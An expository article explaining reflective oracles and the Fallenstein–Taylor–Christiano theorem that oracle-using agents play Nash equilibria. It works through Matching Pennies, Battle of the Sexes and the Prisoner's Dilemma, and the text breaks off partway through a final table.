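# Reflective Oracles and Nash Equilibrium: How Programs That Predict One Another Come to Play Classical Game Theory

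## Why programs cannot simply predict one another, and what a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proved that such devices exist as mathematical objects and used them to connect decision theory with game theory. Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose when it is unsure about the world. Game theory studies several agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Their main theorem is that programs play a Nash equilibrium when they use a reflective oracle to pick their best action in a world that contains the other players' programs. Every Nash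 equilibrium of a game can also arise this way with the right oracle.

Decision theory and game theory both start from an idealised agent, the perfect Bayesian reasoner. It may be uncertain which of several possible worlds it lives in, and it assigns a probability to each, but it can deduce exactly what each of its actions would cause in any one of them. No real agent can do this. Fallenstein and colleagues still accept the idealisation as a first approximation that has been useful in statistics, economics and computer science. But they argue that it causes problems, even for agents with unlimited computing power, once the world contains a second reasoner of the same kind.

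### Games, best responses and equilibrium

Game theorists describe the simplest kind of game in normal form, which lists the players, the actions available to each, and the payoff to every player for every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. The table shows a standard example, Battle of the Sexes, with the payoffs from Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998). Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column. Each cell holds player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

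| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that stand for how much a player values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If player 2 is equally likely to play a or b, player 1's expected utility is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 for action a and ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ for action b. Action a is therefore player 1's best response, the strategy that maximises player 1's expected utility given what the other player does.

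A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. The theory of reflective oracles relies heavily on the fact that a mixed strategy can be a best response only if every action it might produce is itself a best response. Otherwise the player would gain by moving probability from a worse action to a better one.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Battle of the Sexes has three. In one, both players choose a, and in another, both choose b. In the third, player 1 plays a with probability ⅔ and player 2 plays a with probability ⅓. Against player 2's mixture, action a gives player 1 an expected utility of ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ and action b gives ⅔ × 1 = ⅔, so any mixture of the two is a best response. Player 2 also gets ⅔ from either action. Both players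 get less from this equilibrium than from either of the other two, so an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result for anyone.

Players are allowed to use mixed strategies because this guarantees a Nash equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and pure strategies, a classical theorem that Fallenstein (2014) recalls in *Topological truth predicates*. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies alone.

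### Two programs with each other's source code

In Matching Pennies, the usual example of such a game, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each has the other's source code. This arrangement is not paradoxical in itself, because Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, shows how to write two programs that have access to each other's code.

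Each program is deterministic, so it always outputs heads or always outputs tails. Suppose that each predicts the other correctly and then makes the winning choice. They cannot both output heads, because the second player would have predicted heads and chosen tails. The first cannot output heads while the second outputs tails, because the first would have predicted tails and chosen tails too. The other two combinations fail for the same reason, since in each one the losing player would have won with the other action. So no pair of fixed actions is consistent with correct prediction by both players.

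The obvious way to predict a program is to simulate it. If these programs try this, the first simulates the second, the simulated second program simulates the first, and so on without end. Each simulation must wait for the one inside it, so none ever finishes and neither program outputs anything.

One possible fix is a rule for programs that never finish. In Rubinstein's analysis of games between programs that read each other's descriptions, each player has a default action that counts as their move if their program produces no legitimate output. This works very well in some games. For example, if both defaults in Battle of the Sexes are b, player 1 can use a program that simulates the opponent's response to it and copies the result. If the simulation ends, the two actions match, so player 1's action is a best response. If it never ends, the opponent's program never ends either, so both players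 play b, which is a best response to b.

Matching Pennies has no such default. Two programs that simulate each other would both fall back on their default actions, and whatever those are, one player loses and would have won by choosing the other action. Rubinstein also constructs a game, with three actions for one player and two for the other, in which player 1 has no program that best-responds to every opponent. Given any candidate program, he builds an opponent that computes the candidate's choice and then takes an action to which that choice is not a best response.

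Economists knew of this difficulty well before anyone proposed reflective oracles. In a passage from *Modeling Rational Players* that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore (1987) imagined that the players are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited memory) and that they exchange their code numbers before the game begins. A perfectly rational machine ought then to be able to predict its opponents, since it has every detail of their design, and a universal machine, which can run any other, is capable of the prediction. But Binmore wrote that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

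That conclusion is somewhat too strong if it means that computable players can never be rational against one another. In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) showed that two agents whose algorithms are common knowledge can act rationally, with a Nash equilibrium as the outcome, if they play only a natural subset of solvable games and face only opponents who also use rational algorithms. Rationality is possible on many other domains too, but each domain requires its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

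All this may also matter little for actual players. Rubinstein himself thought that the interesting limits on rationality come from time, program size and the capacity to calculate and observe, and he doubted that the absence of an always-rational program did much to support the study of bounded rationality. That seems right for real people and firms, but the regress is still a problem for the ideal of a perfectly rational player, which game theory uses constantly.

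### Why more computing power does not help

Programs might be able to predict one another if they had a halting oracle, a hypothetical device from computability theory that correctly reports, for any ordinary program, whether it ever stops. No ordinary program can do this. A player with a halting oracle could predict any opponent that is an ordinary program, including one that loops forever.

But the opponent has the oracle too, and a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine with a halting oracle, as Fallenstein and colleagues point out. A stronger oracle that covers such machines does not solve the problem, because in a fair game both players get it, and neither can in general predict a machine that has the stronger oracle.

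It is also impossible to build a device that gives definite, correct answers about every machine that uses it. Fallenstein describes a machine that asks the device whether the machine will output heads or tails, then outputs the opposite, so whatever the device answers is false. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalisation. The usual way to avoid the problem is a hierarchy in which each oracle answers questions only about worlds that contain weaker oracles or none. A hierarchy lets a stronger player predict a weaker one, but it doesn't let two equal players predict each other, which is the situation game theory mostly studies.

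Letting the programs flip coins does not solve the problem by itself either. Suppose the players of Matching Pennies are ordinary programs that may also flip coins. To find a best response, each needs the probability that the other will output heads. If each tries to compute that probability from the other's code, and the other's code contains the same computation, they get stuck in the same loop as before. They need some other way to obtain these probabilities.

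### Players as ordinary parts of the world

Classical game theory avoids this problem by allowing mixed strategies from the outset. In Matching Pennies, the unique equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability one half, and neither player has to run the other's source code. Fallenstein and colleagues object that the theory treats players as a special sort of object, since the theorist must list every player to state a game and then assign each one a strategy. In the world, players are physical things, governed by the same laws as everything else and no more fundamental than rocks or clouds.

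The complaint matters more for an agent inside the situation than for a theorist, who generally knows who the players are. An agent that reasons about its surroundings has a model of how they work, and those surroundings may include other agents. In decision theory, the agent works out the consequences of each action in that model, whereas in game theory it must first pick out the other agents, treat them by different rules and solve for an equilibrium. If both theories describe the same ideal reasoner, it should be possible to derive the game-theoretic method from the decision-theoretic one, with the other players treated as ordinary parts of the environment.

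Fallenstein and colleagues treat the environment as a program and the players as smaller programs that run inside it. They suggest picturing a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule) whose laws involve some chance, with the agents as patterns on the grid. The rule does not distinguish an agent's cells from any others. To be a perfect Bayesian reasoner in such a world, an agent must be able to find out how the world program would behave, even though that program contains reasoners as powerful as the agent. A halting oracle cannot provide this, and a perfectly informative oracle cannot exist, so they use an oracle that is slightly less informative.

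### The questions and the permitted answers

The construction starts with the probabilistic oracle machine, a Turing machine with two extra instructions. It can flip a coin that comes up heads with any rational probability, and it can query an oracle O and use the reply in the rest of its computation. The oracle's replies may also be random.

The questions all have one form. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine that halts with probability one and returns either 0 or 1, and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The query asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle replies with 1 for yes or 0 for no. An oracle is reflective if, for every query:

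- whenever M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty;
- whenever M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 0, answer 1 or choose between them at random with any odds. An oracle is called reflective on a set of queries R if it meets the conditions for every query in R, whether or not it meets them for other queries.

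Suppose a machine flips a coin and returns 1 with probability 0.7. When asked whether this probability exceeds a threshold, a reflective oracle must answer 1 if the threshold is 0.5 and 0 if it is 0.9, but may give either answer if it is 0.7. A program can find the probability to any accuracy by asking about 1/2, then 3/4, then 5/8, halving the remaining interval each time. The oracle can answer randomly only when the threshold equals the true probability, and this doesn't disrupt the search because the true probability is then an endpoint of both halves.

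The definition is demanding because M may itself call O. The probability in the two conditions is the probability that M returns 1 when it runs with this same oracle, so changing the oracle's answers changes what the machines do, and therefore which answers are correct. The two conditions require the oracle's answers to be consistent with what the machines then do, but they do not provide a method for computing those answers.

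A further assumption is that different calls to the oracle are statistically independent, even when they concern the same pair (M, p). An oracle is thus completely described by the probability that it answers 1 to each query. Suppose instead that repeating a query always gave the same answer. If a player in Matching Pennies chose heads or tails by calling the oracle, the opponent's program could make the same call, learn the player's action and win every round. With independent calls, the opponent can learn the probability of each action but not which one the player's call selected.

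### A machine that returns the opposite

We can test the definition on the machine that caused the problem. Let M be the machine that asks the oracle the query (M, ½) and returns 0 if the oracle answers 1, and 1 if the oracle answers 0. In symbols, M = 1 − O(M, ½). This is a version of the liar paradox, with a program in place of the sentence "This sentence is false."

Write x for the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The machine then returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

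If x is less than ½, the machine returns 1 more than half the time, so a reflective oracle must answer 1 with certainty. That makes x equal to 1, a contradiction. If x is greater than ½, the machine returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must answer 0 with certainty. That makes x equal to 0, also a contradiction. So x must be ½. The machine then returns 1 exactly half the time, so neither condition applies and the oracle can answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is the solution Fallenstein and colleagues give.

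A deterministic oracle can only have x = 0 or x = 1, and both fail. Allowing the oracle to randomise at the threshold is a small concession, since the question has no clear answer there, but a liar machine forces exactly this case. At every other threshold, the oracle must still answer correctly about the machine. It must say yes when asked whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 0.49, and no when asked the same about 0.51.

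The even odds come from the particular machine and threshold. If a liar machine queries the oracle about itself at the threshold ⅓, the same reasoning requires the machine to return 1 with probability ⅓, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability ⅔. The oracle's probabilities can also be irrational, even though every coin in the machines has rational odds. For example, a machine might query the oracle twice about its own behaviour at the threshold ½ and return 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine returns 1 with probability (1 − x)², because the calls are independent. This must equal ½, so x is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

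For other machines, the conditions allow more than one answer. Suppose a machine M queries the oracle on (M, ½) and returns the reply unchanged. If the oracle always answers 1, M always returns 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, as is answering 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. Unlike a liar machine, which has one consistent solution, this machine has three, so there is more than one reflective oracle. Two reflective oracles can give different answers about the same program and both be correct, because the program behaves differently with each of them.

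### Existence

Each of these machines was easy to handle in isolation. A reflective oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all queries at once, including queries about machines that ask about other machines that ask about the first ones. It is not obvious that these conditions are compatible, but Theorem 2.1 in the paper states that a reflective oracle exists. The theorem also makes the stronger claim that, for any oracle and any set R of queries, there is an oracle that is reflective on R and gives answers with the same probabilities as the original everywhere outside R. One can therefore fix some of the answers in advance and still find consistent answers to the rest.

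The proof treats all the oracle's answer probabilities and the machines' output probabilities as one point in an infinite-dimensional space. It assigns to each point the set of points that would be correct in response to it, then uses a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some point belongs to its own set. Game theorists usually use the same kind of theorem to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

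A fixed-point argument of this sort shows that a solution exists but doesn't provide a way to compute it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) builds on reflective oracles to study agents that learn about each other, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) notes in its summary of that work that the oracles are limit-computable. Roughly, this means an ordinary program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's behaviour, although we may never be able to tell that it has settled. A reflective oracle is therefore still well beyond any practical computer. For certain finite sets of queries, we can do better and construct the answers from the equilibrium of a suitable game.

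Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a version without the restriction to machines that halt. The oracle must still answer yes with certainty if the probability that the machine returns 1 is above the threshold. It must answer no with certainty if the probability that the machine does anything other than return 0, including running forever, is below the threshold. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.8, and either answer is allowed in between. In effect, it can count the runs that never end as ones, as zeros, or as some of each. For machines that always halt, the two probabilities are equal, so this version reduces to the original definition.

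### Where the idea came from

The first published version of the idea is *Topological truth predicates*, which Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, posted on an online research forum in November 2014. Its main construction uses mathematical logic rather than oracle machines. It extends the language of set theory with a symbol for a function that takes two mutually exclusive sentences, subject to a technical condition. The function has the value 0 if one sentence is true, 1 if the other is true, and an arbitrary value between 0 and 1 if neither is. The sentences may mention the function itself. Fallenstein already had games in mind as an application. If the two sentences are "this action is strictly better" and "that action is strictly better", the arbitrary value in the case of a tie becomes a mixed strategy. Fallenstein cites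 as inspirations the way classical game theory gets around diagonalisation and a related principle of Paul Christiano's for probabilistic logic.

Christiano replied in the comments that he liked the model but feared that few people could follow it in that form. He proposed a computational version, which he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Jessica Taylor that April, after a MIRI workshop. He had more or less forgotten it until the post reminded him. His oracle would take a machine and return its approximate output probability, whereas the oracle in the later definition answers yes or no to whether that probability is above a given threshold. Fallenstein took up the suggestion and continued to vary the design, for instance in the post *Multibit reflective oracles* (January 2015).

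In *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, Taylor, posting as jessicata (2015), announced a draft paper with Fallenstein in February on the connection with equilibrium, and credited Christiano's comment for the variant it used. The finished paper, by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, appeared later that year, and Fallenstein and colleagues published a five-page version in the proceedings of a logic conference held in Taipei in October. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* presented the long version together with a companion paper by Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor. The companion applies the same oracles to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, and to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent based on it. The original AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI, for much the same reason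 that the two programs in Matching Pennies cannot simulate each other.

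## Writing an agent that finds its best action with one oracle query

An agent with a reflective oracle can find its best action with a single query. Fallenstein and colleagues first write this agent for the simplest case, a single agent choosing between two actions, 0 and 1. Its world may still contain other programs of the same kind, so the agent has to avoid the endless loops that arise when programs simulate one another.

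### The world program and its counterfactual version

Fallenstein and colleagues write each of the agent's hypotheses about its world as a program that simulates one possible environment and returns a description of what happened. The world program W picks each hypothesis with the probability the agent assigns to it, then runs the one it picked. W therefore includes the agent's uncertainty about the laws of physics and the starting state of the world, and any randomness in the laws themselves. All these programs may query the same oracle as the agent.

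The agent is also a program, A, which W runs when the agent acts. In the paper's example, the agent receives $20 if A returns 0 and $15 if A returns 1.

To choose well, the agent needs the outcome of each action, including the one it will not take. W runs A, so it produces only the result of A's actual choice. The counterfactual world program W_A(a) takes an action a and uses it in place of A's output, leaving everything else unchanged. If the agent is a robot in a cellular automaton, W_A(a) simulates the grid but overwrites the signal from the robot's decision-making component with a. In the example, W_A(0) returns $20 and W_A(1) returns $15. W and W_A must give the same result for the action the agent actually takes, so Fallenstein and colleagues require that W() = W_A(A()).

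A utility function u, stored as a lookup table, assigns each outcome a rational number between 0 and 1. Dividing the dollars by 20 gives u($20) = 1 and u($15) = ¾. U(a) is the expected utility of the outcome of W_A(a). The agent should return the action with the larger U(a). If the two are equal, it may return either or choose at random. This rule is causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, even if something else in the world has predicted that action.

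### Why the agent does not estimate the two utilities

An agent can estimate which action is better by running W_A(0) and W_A(1) many times each and comparing the average utilities. This works in the $20 example, where the world contains no other agents. But if the world contains a second agent that also samples, the two get stuck in the same endless loop as the programs in Matching Pennies.

The oracle can replace the sampling. For each action a, let M_a be a machine that runs W_A(a) once and then returns 1 with probability equal to the utility of the outcome. Overall, M_a returns 1 with probability U(a), so the agent can use oracle queries about M_a to find U(a) to any accuracy by repeatedly halving an interval. It can act once the intervals for the two actions no longer overlap. With utilities of 1 and ¾, this takes at most four queries about each action.

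If the two utilities are equal, the intervals overlap forever and the agent never acts. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, warn against this natural but mistaken idea of computing the values "to sufficient precision". No finite number of queries can distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference. Ties are common in game theory. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, for example, each player's two actions have exactly the same expected utility.

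The agent could instead stop at some fixed precision and accept a small loss. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) considers an agent that knows its environment but has no reflective oracle, and shows that under mild conditions an ordinary program can compute a policy within any chosen margin of the best. For an exactly optimal policy, the paper establishes only limit-computability, because testing whether two values are equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal ones. A small loss rarely matters in practice, but an exact Nash equilibrium requires exact best responses.

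### The comparison machine

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the difficulty by turning the comparison into a question about one machine. The comparison machine E works as follows:

1. It runs W_A(1) and looks up the utility of the outcome.
2. It separately runs W_A(0) and looks up the utility of that outcome.
3. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability (u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1)/2, and returns 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

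Both utilities lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and halving the result gives a number between 0 and 1, which is a valid probability. This number is also rational, so a probabilistic oracle machine can flip a coin with that bias.

The two worlds may involve chance, so the coin's bias can vary from one run of E to the next. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so the overall probability that E returns 1 is

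P(E = 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

This probability is above ½ when action 1 has the higher expected utility, below ½ when action 0 does, and equal to ½ when they tie.

The agent is then A = O(E, ½). It asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability greater than ½ and returns the reply as its action. It doesn't need to detect ties, because any reply is acceptable in a tie.

The agent passes E's code to the oracle instead of running it. An oracle call is a single step of computation, so A always halts and other programs can safely run it. If W_A contains other agents built the same way, each makes one call and stops, so W_A does not get stuck in a chain of simulations.

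### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 in the paper states that the oracle O is reflective on the single query (E, ½) if and only if A = O(E, ½) returns a utility-maximising action. That is, A must return 1 with certainty when U(1) > U(0), and 0 with certainty when U(1) < U(0). In a tie, A may return either action with any probability.

Suppose first that O is reflective on the query. If U(1) > U(0), then E returns 1 with probability above ½, so O must answer 1 with certainty and the agent takes action 1. If U(1) < U(0), then E returns 1 with probability below ½, so O must answer 0 with certainty and the agent takes action 0. If U(1) = U(0), both actions are optimal.

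For the other direction, suppose that A returns a utility-maximising action. If E returns 1 with probability above ½, then U(1) > U(0), so A returns 1 with certainty. A's output is simply the oracle's answer, so O answers 1 with certainty, as the definition of reflectivity demands. If E returns 1 with probability below ½, the same argument shows that O answers 0 with certainty. If the probability is exactly ½, the definition demands nothing. So O is reflective on (E, ½). ∎

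The second half of the proof shows that a less reliable oracle wouldn't be enough. If O answered 1 a tenth of the time in the $20 example, the agent would lose $5 a tenth of the time.

The theorem does not require the oracle's other answers to be correct. If another program in the world relies on a wrong answer, U(0) and U(1) already account for its resulting behaviour, because E runs with the same oracle. The agent therefore still picks the better action given that behaviour. By the existence theorem for reflective oracles, an oracle that is reflective on (E, ½) always exists.

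### Twenty dollars or fifteen

In the paper's example, the utilities are 1 for action 0 and ¾ for action 1, so E returns 1 with probability (¾ − 1 + 1)/2 = ⅜. This is below ½, so a reflective oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20.

The agent takes the $20 every time because the oracle's answer depends only on which side of ½ E's probability of returning 1 is on. An agent that ran E and acted on its output would take the worse action three times in eight. The size of the difference in payoff doesn't matter. If action 1 paid $19.99, E would return 1 with probability 0.49975, and the oracle would still answer 0 with certainty.

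The same query also handles uncertainty about the world, without the agent having to average over its hypotheses itself. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the payoffs above and 0.2 to a second hypothesis, in which action 0 pays nothing and action 1 still pays $15. Then U(0) = 0.8 and U(1) = 0.75. The coin in E has bias ⅜ when the simulated action 0 pays $20 and ⅞ when it pays nothing, so E returns 1 with probability 0.8 × ⅜ + 0.2 × ⅞ = 0.475, and the agent chooses action 0. If the second hypothesis had probability 0.3, E would return 1 with probability 0.525, and the agent would choose action 1.

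### Agents that act repeatedly

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* extends the construction to an agent that acts repeatedly and receives a reward at each step. The comparison machine now compares the best long-run value the agent can achieve after each of the two actions, and the agent again makes one query per step at the threshold ½.

A long-run value can be a sum of infinitely many rewards, with later rewards counting for less, so a machine may be able to approximate it but not calculate it exactly. The machine can still flip a coin with exactly the right bias. Wyeth and colleagues describe a procedure that draws a random number digit by digit while refining its estimate of the bias, and stops once the digits determine whether the number is above or below the bias. With probability one, the procedure stops after finitely many steps.

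*A Formal Solution* also notes that a deterministic optimal policy always exists, but that a program with a reflective oracle typically cannot compute one, again because of ties. A rule such as "take action 0 if the values are equal" requires the program to recognise when the values are equal, and it can't determine this from the oracle's answers.

### Three or more actions

With more actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then compares action 2 with the better of those, and so on. To compare the best action so far, b, with a new action c, it uses a separate machine that flips a coin with bias (u(W_A(c)) − u(W_A(b)) + 1)/2. The agent switches to c if the oracle answers 1 and keeps b if it answers 0. With n actions it makes n − 1 queries, so it still always halts.

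If the oracle is reflective on all possible comparisons, the agent's favourite is always at least as good as every action it has considered so far. This is true at the start, when the agent has considered only action 0. If a new action is strictly better, the oracle answers 1 and the agent switches, and if it is strictly worse, the agent keeps its favourite. If they tie, either choice is still at least as good as every action considered. Once the agent has considered every action, its favourite is therefore optimal.

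Fallenstein and colleagues correctly say that adding actions does not substantially change the analysis, but one half of Theorem 3.1 no longer holds, because the agent can then be optimal even if the oracle is not reflective on every comparison. Suppose three actions have utilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the oracle wrongly ranks the first action above the second, the agent still switches to the third.

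The agent can still produce any mixture of tied actions, which matters for mixed strategies. Suppose actions 0, 1 and 2 tie, and we want the agent to choose them with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Every comparison has probability exactly ½, so the oracle may answer with any odds. Suppose it answers in favour of action 1 over action 0 with probability ⅖, and in favour of action 2 over the winner with probability ⅙. The agent then chooses action 2 with probability ⅙, action 1 with probability ⅖ × ⅚ = ⅓, and action 0 with probability ⅗ × ⅚ = ½. In general, the oracle should answer in favour of each new action with probability equal to that action's share of the total target probability of the actions considered so far, including the new one. This assumes that the actions remain tied when the odds change, which need not be true if other agents respond to those odds.

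### Where an implementation can go wrong

We must scale the utilities before using them in E. With the raw dollar amounts in the $20 example, the coin's bias would be (15 − 20 + 1)/2 = −2, which is not a probability. Replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1 would give a valid probability, but it can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose action 0 always pays $15, and action 1 pays $20 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of $12. If we used unscaled dollars and replaced the out-of-range values, the coin's bias would be 1 when action 1 paid $20 and 0 otherwise, so E would return 1 with probability 0.6 and the agent would wrongly choose action 1. If we first divide the dollars by 20, E returns 1 with probability 0.425, and the agent correctly chooses action 0.

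Any finite list of rational utilities that are not all equal can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. This doesn't change which action is best, provided every run of the world produces an outcome. If some runs produce no outcome, adding a positive constant to the utility of every outcome makes those runs worse by comparison. *On the Computability of AIXI* attaches a similar condition to rescaling rewards.

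Runs that never end also cause a more basic problem. Suppose action 0 pays $15 for certain, while action 1 pays $20 half the time and otherwise sends the world program into an endless loop. E then returns 1 with probability 5/16, returns 0 with probability 3/16, and otherwise never stops. Under the original definition, (E, ½) is not a valid query, so the oracle may give any answer. The version for machines that may not halt also allows either answer, because the probability that E returns 1 is not above ½ and the probability that it does not return 0 is not below ½. The agent could therefore take either action, even though the two are not tied.

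*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives a way to turn a machine that may loop into one that halts with probability one. The new machine starts with the threshold ½, asks the oracle about the old machine at that threshold, and flips a fair coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer. On tails, it uses the answer to move the threshold up to ¾ or down to ¼, then repeats, halving the size of the move each time. The new machine is at least as likely as the old one to return 0, and at least as likely to return 1. Applying this to M_0 and M_1 and comparing the results gives a valid query.

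However, this doesn't determine how bad an endless run is. In the example, action 0 is worth ¾, and the repaired version of M_1 may return 1 with any probability between ½ and 1, depending on the oracle, so either action could be better. A designer who wants endless runs to count as bad can put a time limit in the world program and give runs that exceed it a utility of 0, although this also penalises runs that would have finished after the limit.

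An agent with a perfect oracle can still choose badly if W_A is wrong. Suppose the designer swaps the payoffs by mistake, so that W_A(0) returns $15 and W_A(1) returns $20. The agent takes action 1 and receives $15. Theorem 3.1 still holds, because the agent has maximised expected utility according to W_A. The requirement that W() = W_A(A()) rules out this mistake, because the real outcome W() is $15 and W_A(1) is $20.

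The requirement can't catch every error, though, because it only concerns the action that the agent takes. If W_A(0) returned $10 and W_A(1) returned $15, the agent would again take action 1 and receive $15. This matches W_A(1), so the requirement would be met even though action 0 would have paid $20. The designer can avoid both errors by writing the world as a single program F that takes the agent's action as an input, and defining W_A(a) as F(a) and W() as F(A()).

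## Putting several agents in one game: the Nash equilibrium theorem and its converse

To model a world with several agents, Fallenstein and colleagues use n copies of the earlier agent design, and they don't tell any agent which parts of the world are players. The program F now takes a list of n actions, one from each agent, and returns a description of what happens, so the world program is W() = F(A_1(), …, A_n()). F can be a detailed simulation, or it can just return the list of actions.

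### One comparison machine for each agent

To work out what agent i causes by taking action a, we give F the action a as its i-th input and let the other agents supply the rest:

W_i(a) = F(A_1(), …, a, …, A_n()).

Agent i has its own utility function u_i, and U_i(a) is the expected utility of W_i(a). As in the single-agent case, the comparison machine E_i returns 1 with probability (u_i(W_i(1)) − u_i(W_i(0)) + 1)/2, and the agent is A_i = O(E_i, ½).

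These definitions are circular. With two agents, E_1 runs A_2, which passes the code of E_2 to the oracle, and E_2 runs A_1, which passes the code of E_1. The text of E_1 would therefore have to include the text of E_2, which would have to include the text of E_1, so we can't write these programs by pasting one into the other. Kleene's second recursion theorem solves this problem by guaranteeing that a program can obtain its own source code as data. We can write one program E that takes an agent's number i as input, and define E_i as E run on i. Whenever E has to run agent j, it attaches the number j to its own code and passes the result to the oracle.

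The programs also don't loop forever, provided that F always stops. E_i runs F twice, and each time the other n − 1 agents make one oracle call each, so E_i stops after 2(n − 1) oracle calls and one coin flip.

### The equilibrium theorem

Let s_i be the probability that A_i returns 1. Then s_1, …, s_n are mixed strategies in a normal-form game with two actions per player. Player i's payoff for actions (a_1, …, a_n) is the expected value of u_i(F(a_1, …, a_n)), since F may involve chance. By Theorem 4.1 of the paper, the strategies (s_1, …, s_n) are a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if O is reflective on the n queries (E_1, ½), …, (E_n, ½).

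The proof applies the single-agent theorem once for each player. Separate oracle calls are independent, so the other agents in W_i(a) choose their actions independently, each with its own probability s_j, as game theory assumes for players with mixed strategies. U_i(a) is therefore player i's expected payoff from action a against the others' strategies.

Now s_i is a best response if and only if player i gives no probability to a worse action. By Theorem 3.1, this holds if and only if O is reflective on (E_i, ½). The strategies are a Nash equilibrium when this is true of every player, which means that O is reflective on all n queries. ∎

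Each agent in this argument picks its best action in a world that contains the others. No agent solves for an equilibrium or even represents the situation as a game. The equilibrium arises because the oracle's n answers must all be correct at once, given the behaviour they produce.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate (action 1) or defect (action 0). The payoffs here already lie between 0 and 1.

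| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | ⅔, ⅔ | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 0 | ⅓, ⅓ |

If player 2 cooperates with probability s, player 1's expected utility is ⅔s from cooperating and s + ⅓(1 − s) = ⅓ + ⅔s from defecting. The difference is −⅓ for every value of s, so E_1 returns 1 with probability (−⅓ + 1)/2 = ⅓. The game is symmetric, so E_2 also returns 1 with probability ⅓.

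Since ⅓ is below ½, a reflective oracle must answer 0 to both queries, and both agents defect. Each gets ⅓, although each would have got ⅔ if both had cooperated. Every reflective oracle gives this result, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. This is true even though each agent has access to the other's code and the two programs are identical apart from the number attached to them.

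### Every equilibrium has an oracle

The converse is that every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs is played under some reflective oracle. To represent such a game, Fallenstein and colleagues let F return the list of actions unchanged, and u_i looks up player i's payoff for that list. Given an equilibrium (s_1, …, s_n), we construct the oracle as follows:

1. Take any oracle O that answers 1 to each query (E_i, ½) with probability s_i. Its other answers can be as wrong as we like.
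2. The agents now play the equilibrium, so by Theorem 4.1 O is reflective on these n queries.
3. Let R contain every other query. By part (ii) of the existence theorem, Theorem 2.1, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and still gives the old answers to the n queries.

We still have to check that the old answers are correct for O′, because the correct answer about E_i depends on what E_i does, and E_i now runs with O′. F makes no oracle calls of its own, so the only calls during a run of E_i come from the other agents, and these are all queries of the form (E_j, ½). O′ answers those exactly as O did, so E_i returns 1 with the same probability as before. The old answers are therefore still correct, and O′ is reflective on all queries.

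In step 3, changing the oracle could change which pairs (M, p) count as queries, because a pair counts only if M halts with that oracle. The version of the theorem for machines that may not halt avoids this because it applies to every pair.

Battle of the Sexes illustrates the result. We halve its payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let action 1 stand for a and action 0 for b. Then E_1 returns 1 with probability ¼ + ¾s_2, and E_2 returns 1 with probability ¾s_1. The table gives the oracle's answers for each of the three equilibria.

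| Equilibrium | Probability that O answers 1 to (E_1, ½) | Probability that O answers 1 to (E_2, ½) | P(E_1 = 1) | P(E_2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play a | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ |
| Both play b | 0 | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
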